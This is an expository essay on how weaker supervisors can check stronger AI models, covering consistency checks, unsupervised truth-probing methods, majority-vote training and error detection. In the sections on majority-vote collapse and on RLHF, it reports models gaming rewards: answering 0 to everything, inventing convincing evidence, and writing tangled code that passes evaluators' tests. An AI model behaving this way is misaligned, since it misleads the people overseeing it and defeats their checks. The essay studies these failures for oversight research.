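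AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best humans. Metaculus regularly has a team of ten professional forecasters compete with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The smaller gap is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone.

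Both sides of that dispute rely on resolved questions, and neither uses consistency to decide who is better. The consistency check with the highest correlation could mislead them if they used it, because it requires conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted still rank them below top superforecasters on conditional questions. A model could therefore match the best humans on ordinary questions and still fail this check solely because of its conditional forecasts.

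### Consistent wrong answers on financial exams

To judge how much to trust a particular answer, we need to know how often right and wrong answers pass the check, which correlations between models don't measure. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, report these rates for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew 200 questions from each of four datasets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, the Chartered Market Technician exam, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They then changed the questions in up to ten ways, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them or by reordering the options, and made three variants for each kind of change.

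An observation is one question with one kind of change applied to it. It counts as consistent if the original answer and the answers to the variants have an agreement score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,579 | 1,577 | 21,156 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 | 2,014 |
| Total | 20,792 | 2,378 | 23,170 |

Correct answers passed the consistency check 92.5% of the time, and wrong ones passed 60.2% of the time. There were 10.5 correct answers for every wrong one overall, 16.1 among the answers that passed, and 2.0 among those that failed. Passing therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.5, and failing divided them by about 5.3. A failure is much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a pass is that it is correct, but two-thirds of the answers that failed were still correct.

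Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This would discard about a tenth of all answers, but 60% of the errors would remain.

The check's *detection power*, the probability that it catches a real error, was therefore only 40%. It also varied widely between datasets. It was 52% on the easier level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam but 17% on FinQA, where 271 of the 327 wrong answers were consistent. This is surprising because FinQA isn't multiple choice, and a model that was guessing would rarely arrive at the same wrong number several times. A supervisor who assumed that the exam's detection power held for FinQA would have expected to catch about three times as many errors as the check did.

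Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent wrong answers were identical across all the variants. They conclude that the models had stable preferences for these answers, which further sampling would not reveal. They also emphasize that the threshold makes little difference, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the share of observations that are consistent but wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. For multiple-choice questions, though, the scoring formula largely guarantees this. If three of the four answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four to agree. The result shows that wrong answers are often unanimous, but it isn't independent evidence that a stricter test would fail to catch them.

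The 23,170 observations aren't independent either. The researchers tested each model in three setups, which differed in the models that wrote and validated the variants. A question that a model always gets wrong can therefore count up to thirty times, and the 2,014 wrong answers come from at most 800 questions. The percentages still describe these data fairly, but they are less precise than they would be with 23,170 independent observations.

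A second model would not have caught all of the remaining errors. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they both answered. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent failures would have produced about 45 shared errors, so the actual number is 3.5 times as high. This comparison may understate the overlap. The expected 45 corresponds to each model being wrong about 10% of the time, which is close to the overall error rate and about twice the rate of consistent errors. If the 45 covers errors of every kind, it should be compared with all 282 items on which both models were wrong, which is more than six times as many. Some of the overlap arises because some questions are harder for every model.

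### Errors that survive repetition

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question again, because its answers are partly random and can differ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's most likely answer a *self-consistent* error if it is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

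Repetition can therefore expose a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose that a small model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and a larger one makes 150, and that 100 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Repeating the questions can expose two-thirds of the small model's errors but only a third of the larger model's. A supervisor who found 50 errors in the larger model's answers and assumed that the check still caught two-thirds of them would estimate that it had made 75 errors instead of 150.

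Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. By definition, self-consistent errors don't vary, so the detector tends to rate them as less suspicious than correct answers that vary a little.

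A second model can sometimes help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the large overlap on the financial exams, because even 9.6% can be well above chance. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 3% of all questions, for instance, 9.6% would be about three times the share expected by chance. Tan and colleagues used the difference between models to build a better detector, which also examines a second model's internal activity as it reads the first model's answer. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters slightly improved the detection of errors made by a model with 7 billion. Training the detector required labels.

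Comparing how consistently two models repeat their answers can also rank them wrongly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But the most common answer was correct only 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of the questions with the same prompt for both models, the difference in consistency was the same, and both models were right 48% of the time.

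High agreement among GPT-4.1's samples was also weak evidence that an answer was correct. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2. When GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, the error rate was 28% for answers with high agreement and 42% overall, which multiplied the odds by about 1.9. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that the factor of 1.5 from the financial exams applies to a new student, because the factor depends on the model and the prompt even within one family of models and one set of questions.

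### Judges that are reliable but wrong

Developers often use a language model as the supervisor to judge which of two answers is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B was the most reliable when asked the same question again, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. When the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time instead of half. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct verdicts, its agreement with those verdicts was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

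Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent when a question was repeated. Repeating the question therefore cannot detect this fault, while reversing the order of the answers reveals it every time.

A judge with little position bias can still be bad at telling which answer is better. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, but its agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench was lower (0.37 versus 0.55). A supervisor who chose between the two by position bias alone would have picked the less accurate judge.

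## What happens when models are selected or trained for consistency

Even without consistency training, models give many of their wrong answers consistently. Training for consistency can add to these errors. A student that says yes to both a statement and its negation has made exactly one error. It can remove the contradiction either by correcting that error or by changing its correct answer, which leaves it with two errors.

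Suppose a student contradicts itself on 20 such pairs, and training resolves 14 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly. Its errors on these pairs fall from 20 to 12, but the check no longer flags any of the pairs, even though both answers are wrong in 6 of them. If training had resolved 6 pairs correctly and 14 incorrectly, the student would make 28 errors and still pass the check. The same applies when a developer trains several students and keeps the most consistent one. Something other than the check has to make the correct resolution more likely than the incorrect one.

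### Searching a model's activations for truth

A language model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed reading a model's answers from its activations instead of its output. A model that imitates people may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain the information needed for the right answer. The paper introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method to search for this information without labels.

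For each yes/no question, the researchers write one text for each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these $x^+$ and $x^-$. They record the model's activations for both. From the activations of each "yes" text they subtract the average over all "yes" texts, and they do the same for the "no" texts, so that the method doesn't simply learn to recognize the last word. Then they train a *probe*, a small function that computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all questions:

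$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize it. The second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0, which rules out that probe. A probe that outputs 0 for every text would minimize the second term but not the first. Both terms are zero only if the probe gives one text of each pair a 1 and the other a 0.

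Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the researchers put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

But the loss doesn't determine which text in a pair is true. A perfect probe with true and false swapped throughout would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the better of the two possible accuracies on each test set, which requires labels. They add that, in principle, conjunctions could show which text is true without labels. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Swapping true and false would make A false and "A and B" true, which is impossible.

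### Any labeling can minimize the loss

The ambiguity goes far beyond this one swap. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every possible yes/no labeling of the questions is optimal under this loss. Let $h$ assign a 0 or a 1 to each question $q$ in any way at all, and take the probe with

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

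The first term of the loss is then $[h(q) - (1-(1-h(q)))]^2 = [h(q)-h(q)]^2 = 0$. The second is $\min\{h(q),\, 1-h(q)\}^2$, which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is 0. A sum of squares can't be negative, so no probe does better. The probe's answer to a question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which equals $h(q)$. It therefore reproduces the arbitrary labeling exactly. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ such labelings, and only one of them is the answer key. (A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.)

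A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from yes to no, like the flipped answer key but for one question. The first term of the loss is 0.01 either way, because the sums, 1.1 and 0.9, both differ from 1 by 0.1. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as an unmotivated bias in the original formula. In their symmetrical version, the loss stays the same. We can flip the answers to any set of questions this way, so for any probe and any other labeling, another probe gives that labeling with the same symmetrical loss.

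The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A probe that computes a weighted sum can't express every labeling of a large dataset, and the labeling it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues expected the probe to learn whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on movie reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, the probes classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to chance (50%). The researchers trained the probe 50 times from different random starting points, and in a substantial number of runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding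 groups in unlabeled data also separated the prompts by added word instead of by sentiment.

A more realistic version replaced the words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen view of the review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's view. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was this clear only if the prompt repeated her view emphatically. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, without giving her answers, and almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies.

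A supervisor can play the same role as Alice. A student that has learned from a supervisor's answers may represent those answers more prominently than the truth. A probe could then satisfy the loss perfectly by predicting the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

Even when contrast-consistent search succeeds, consistency may contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that a much simpler method, which doesn't use the consistency loss, is 97 to 98% as effective. This method takes the difference between the activations for the two texts in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.

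### Labels that predict one another

Negation is a weak constraint, but a pretrained model contains many other expectations about which answers belong together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use these expectations in a method called *internal coherence maximization*. The model labels a set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the labels that best predict one another. If claim $x_i$ has label $y_i$, the score of a full set of labels is

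$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled claims}) - I,$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability, $I$ is the number of logical inconsistencies and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

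Llama models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels, both on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at judging solutions to grade-school math problems. They were better at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies than models trained on human annotators' judgments. Wen and colleagues write that the results seemed too good to be true. They reran the method on files without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

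In another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Internal coherence maximization reached 80% accuracy, matching training on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged about 60%. The human labels were perfectly consistent, even though those for the training examples were only 53.8% accurate. The student was clearly superior to the available supervisors without learning from any labels, but we know this only because the bloggers had reported their gender.

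Wen and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale. They labeled 5,000 pairs of replies with it, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels. The reward model used for Claude 4 Opus rated it higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

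The logical rules can't explain this success, because they exclude so little. For math problems, the rule is that two different answers can't both be correct. Labeling every solution false satisfies this rule, and these labels also predict one another almost perfectly, so a useless labeling may have the highest score. The method therefore depends on the search finding a more useful labeling, and on the model representing the concept strongly. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem suggested that definition.

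### Where the correct answers come from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision is already present in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Internal coherence maximization optimizes a closely related quantity. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that rises as the model's probabilities get closer to those of the process that generates the correct answers. The theorem assumes some labeled examples, and they stress that maximizing a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice. The theorem can't certify a student without labels, because nobody can measure how close the model's probabilities are to those of the process that generates the correct answers.

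Even a model with exactly the right probabilities can lose accuracy by maximizing coherence. In one of the paper's examples, the model must guess which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. There is a 30% chance that they use mayonnaise on both. The other 70% is split evenly among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer because it is the most likely combination, while each of the others has a probability of 17.5%. But mayonnaise has a 30% chance of being right for each food, while mustard has a 35% chance for burgers and ketchup a 35% chance for fries. Answering mayonnaise twice therefore produces 1.4 errors on average, compared with 1.3 for mustard and ketchup. Superiority depends on the number of errors, so mustard and ketchup is the better answer despite being less coherent.

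In practice, optimizing too hard is a larger problem. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 math problems repeatedly, each time using its current answers to other problems as examples. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow and inaccurate set. They reduced this by mixing in answers the model gave under its original prompt. Average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels.

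### Stress tests

The standard datasets may make these methods look better than they are. In most of them, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without these advantages. They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. The substitute repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as the original's. The paper also tests methods that learn from labels on easy questions and then answer harder ones.

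The researchers added a distracting feature to pairs of solutions to math problems by having a character in the prompt agree with one solution, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

The failure was clearer on political statements. Each statement had two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method predicted political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and almost every method still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes.

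The second challenge was a lack of negative examples. For example, a supervisor who wants to detect malicious code will probably have mostly harmless code to learn from. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it rated a random safe script above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99 or 100% of the training scripts were safe, none of the methods that used them scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On math problems, contrast-consistent search did considerably worse when every training solution was right than when half were, but at least about as well when every solution was wrong.

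The third challenge mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them were nearly as confident about the value judgments.

None of the methods performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining them helped only partly. Even the unsupervised probes had some help from labels, which the researchers used to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of math and politics. They mainly warn that such failures can go unnoticed. For example, a method that classifies statements by political leaning instead of truth can still give confident, consistent answers, so someone without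 labels to check them against may see nothing wrong.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning pushes models toward consistency even more strongly. In a normal math setup, a model produces several solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each correct final answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with the model's most common answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one that matched its most common answer.

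If 60% of a model's solutions to a problem reach the right answer, this reward pushes that share toward 100%. But if 30% of its solutions to another problem are right and 50% share the same wrong answer, the reward pushes the share of right solutions toward zero. Before training, the disagreement among solutions to the second problem is a sign that the answer may be wrong, but training removes the disagreement without correcting the error.

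The model nevertheless improved at first. It was trained on three collections of problems, and each time its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers. With the third, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy kept pace with ordinary training at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Rewards jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

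They recommend stopping before the collapse and using a small set of labeled problems to find the right moment. There was also a warning sign that needed no labels, a sudden, large increase in the distance between the model's outputs and those of the original model. A supervisor could watch for such a jump, but its absence wouldn't show that the majority answers were right.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an especially clear case of collapse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science problems with the same kind of reward. After 846 steps, it answered 0 to every problem and received the full reward because all its solutions agreed. Its reasoning could still be correct. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave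 0 as its final answer. This model would pass every paraphrase check, and even a check that doubling the water doubles the sucrose, because twice 0 is 0.

Only the models in that study with extra training in mathematics improved reliably with majority voting. A Llama model that had failed began to benefit after the researchers trained it on worked solutions to 43,500 math problems, but they had kept only solutions with correct final answers. They had also used correct answers to choose the problems for the majority-vote experiments, keeping only those that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Labels therefore contributed to the results even though the reward didn't use them.

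### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority, which it couldn't do if it only strengthened each problem's most common answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at many problems together. Each training step adds up the changes from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to the model. In a batch of about 100 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but many can do harm if their effects add up.

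Suppose every problem pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and one problem in five also has a wrong majority that adds a push of five units. If these wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number. In a batch of 25 problems, the useful push is 25 units and the wrong one about 11. In a batch of 2,500, the useful push is 2,500 units and the wrong one only about 112. But if the wrong pushes all point the same way, they add up to 25 units in the first batch and 2,500 in the second, as much as the useful push. The paper proves that, in general, errors become negligible in a large enough batch, however common they are, unless they share a direction.

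To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed how training with different rewards would change a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured the cosine between each change and the one produced by correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Estimated cosine with correct labels |
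|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors in a fifth of the rewards did no measurable harm to the direction of training. The same number of errors nearly ruined it when the researchers instead reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. For majority voting, the estimated cosine, which can exceed 1 although a true cosine can't, was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

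They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same problems, once with each reward. The model's original majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult problems outside the training data. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model must have learned something from other problems that helped with these.

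Training on correct labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On a standard set of 500 problems, majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, and correct labels raised it by 26. But majority votes raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 by only 3 points, compared with 10 for correct labels. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more often.

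Majority-vote training also made agreement less informative about accuracy. At the start, the share of responses that agreed with the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points during majority-vote training but stayed at 9 to 10 points during training on correct labels.

The argument applies when wrong answers are specific to individual problems, the batches are large and varied, and the votes come from the current version of the model. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail for widely shared misconceptions, or when training repeats the same problems until errors on them accumulate. It may also fail for errors copied from the supervisor, because a supervisor who misunderstands a rule will make the same mistake on every problem that involves it.

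The evidence also covers only short runs. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 steps of 256 problems, or about 5,000 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model peaked after roughly 6,000 to 10,000 problems. The two models and setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a result from the first 20 steps can't rule out a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues tracked the errors for nine steps, and over that period the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

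### Forecasts adjusted to agree

Paleka and colleagues tried to make a forecaster more consistent without training it. Their arbitrage measure finds the prices at which a trader profits most from a forecaster's contradictions, and these prices don't contradict each other. The *ArbitrageForecaster* uses them as its new forecasts. Given a question, it generates related ones, gets a probability for each from an ordinary language model, removes the contradictions and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. For example, if the model gives both rain and no rain 60%, the ArbitrageForecaster gives rain 50%.

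This doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check in question. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60% and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The ArbitrageForecaster answers the first question by combining 50% and 60% into about 55%, and the second by combining 60% and 70% into about 65%, so the two answers are still 10 points apart. The researchers therefore applied the procedure up to four times, each time adjusting the forecasts from the previous round.

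In one experiment, researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them consistent under negation, under paraphrase, under both, or with the rule that a probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional probabilities. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, and further rounds helped more. Consistency improved most for negation and least for the weighted-average rule. But the forecasts didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks, or more accurate.

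Accuracy does not necessarily improve, because the ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the adjusted forecasts. In the rain example, moving the forecast for rain from 60% to 50% raises the squared error from 0.16 to 0.25 if it rains, but lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.25 if it stays dry.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well on it without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the model is likely to fail, and they expect that passing many different checks is hard without a coherent picture of the world. The adjustments didn't reliably carry over to other checks, so a supervisor can still expose a forecaster's contradictions with checks that played no part in building it. To keep such checks useful, developers have to leave them out of both training and model selection.

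## Mistakes that a weaker supervisor can verify

A failed consistency check shows that at least one of several answers is wrong. Sometimes a supervisor can show that a particular answer is wrong, for instance by running a program and watching it crash. But the supervisor doesn't know how many errors the student made or how likely it is to catch each one, and the number of verified mistakes depends on both.

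### Error rate times detection power

Suppose that a student gets a share $e$ of $n$ answers wrong, and that the supervisor's detection power is $d$, so it catches each error with probability $d$. On average it will then find

$$n \times e \times d$$

mistakes. If model A makes 20 errors in 100 answers and the supervisor catches 80% of them, it finds 16. If model B makes 25 errors that are harder to spot, and the supervisor catches only 40% of them, it finds 10. Model B looks better, although it made five more errors.

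The supervisor has only the counts of verified mistakes, 16 for model A and 10 for model B. Model B could have made just those 10 mistakes, or it could have gotten all 100 answers wrong and had only a tenth of its mistakes caught. With 25 actual mistakes, model B will look better than model A whenever the supervisor catches fewer than 16 of them, or 64%.

The same problem arises when a supervisor compares its own answers with the student's. If it reviews its answers using the same knowledge that produced them, it will probably miss many of its errors, which makes the student look worse. If the student's errors are too subtle for the supervisor to detect, the student looks better. We can't tell which bias is larger without estimating the supervisor's power to detect each model's errors.

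### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve, can make the model's errors harder to catch without making them rarer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models.

One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to read each program and run their own tests on it. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how often evaluators accepted wrong ones. They trained one version of the reading model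 with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
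| Increase in overall approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers on both tasks. Overall approval rose too, but the models' accuracy barely changed.

The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the change reflects how well evaluators detected errors, not how many errors the model made. Out of 100 wrong reading answers, evaluators rejected 59 before RLHF and 35 afterwards. Someone who counted rejections would think that the model had eliminated two-fifths of these errors, when it had eliminated none. Rejecting answers by coin toss would have caught about 50. These figures overstate what evaluators could verify, because the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

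The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was better, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

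When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused most of the effect. In the programming experiment, the flawed reward came from tests rather than directly from people. It went to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The programming result also rests on only ten evaluators. Nine made more mistakes after RLHF, but the average increase was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

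These supervisors were short of time rather than less capable than the models, and people with an hour per program would have caught more errors. The experiment still shows that detection power can change a great deal during training, so a supervisor can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

### Help from critics

A supervisor can catch more mistakes by having another model look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so that the researchers could check whether a reviewer had found it.

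The critic found substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. They tended to make fewer comments than the critic, and some lacked the specialist knowledge a task required.

It's harder to say how many of a model's natural errors the critic would catch. The contractors inserted bugs that an existing critic had missed in at least one of three attempts, so these bugs were unusually hard to find. The researchers also used a set of natural bugs, but people had already noticed each one, so the set contained none of the errors that people overlook. Both sets can be used to compare reviewers on those bugs, but they don't measure detection power over all the student's errors.

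Results on artificial errors can be badly misleading. A method that uses a model's activations had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues adapted it to detect the errors of their own programming model, which nobody had trained to deceive, it did little better than guessing. Planted errors can still help to estimate detection power, but only if they resemble the real ones.

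McAleese and colleagues also applied their critic to ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% similarly poorly. The ratio of these rates doesn't measure how much the critic improves detection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that the critic had not filtered. But the results do show that the first reviewers had missed real problems, or at least problems that a second person took seriously.

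The other 76% of the critic's reports didn't persuade the reviewer that the answer was substantially worse. Some may have been minor complaints, and others may have described bugs that didn't exist, so somebody has to check a critic's objection before counting it as a mistake. The critic reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, and critiques that listed more problems contained both more real bugs and more false ones. When contractors edited the critic's reports, the edited versions caught about as many bugs and contained fewer false claims.

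If a critic doubles the supervisor's detection power, the number of verified mistakes will double even if the student is no worse than before. To compare an old and a new student fairly, we have to review both with the same help, and even then the new student's errors may be harder to catch.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two reviewers is informative only to the extent that their errors differ. Two reviewers that each catch 60% of errors together catch 84% if they miss errors independently, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. The paper pairs each claim with its complement to find, without labels, a minimum number of errors that two models share. For instance, if both models accept a statement and its negation, they have both accepted whichever one is false. This minimum was above zero for most pairs of models.

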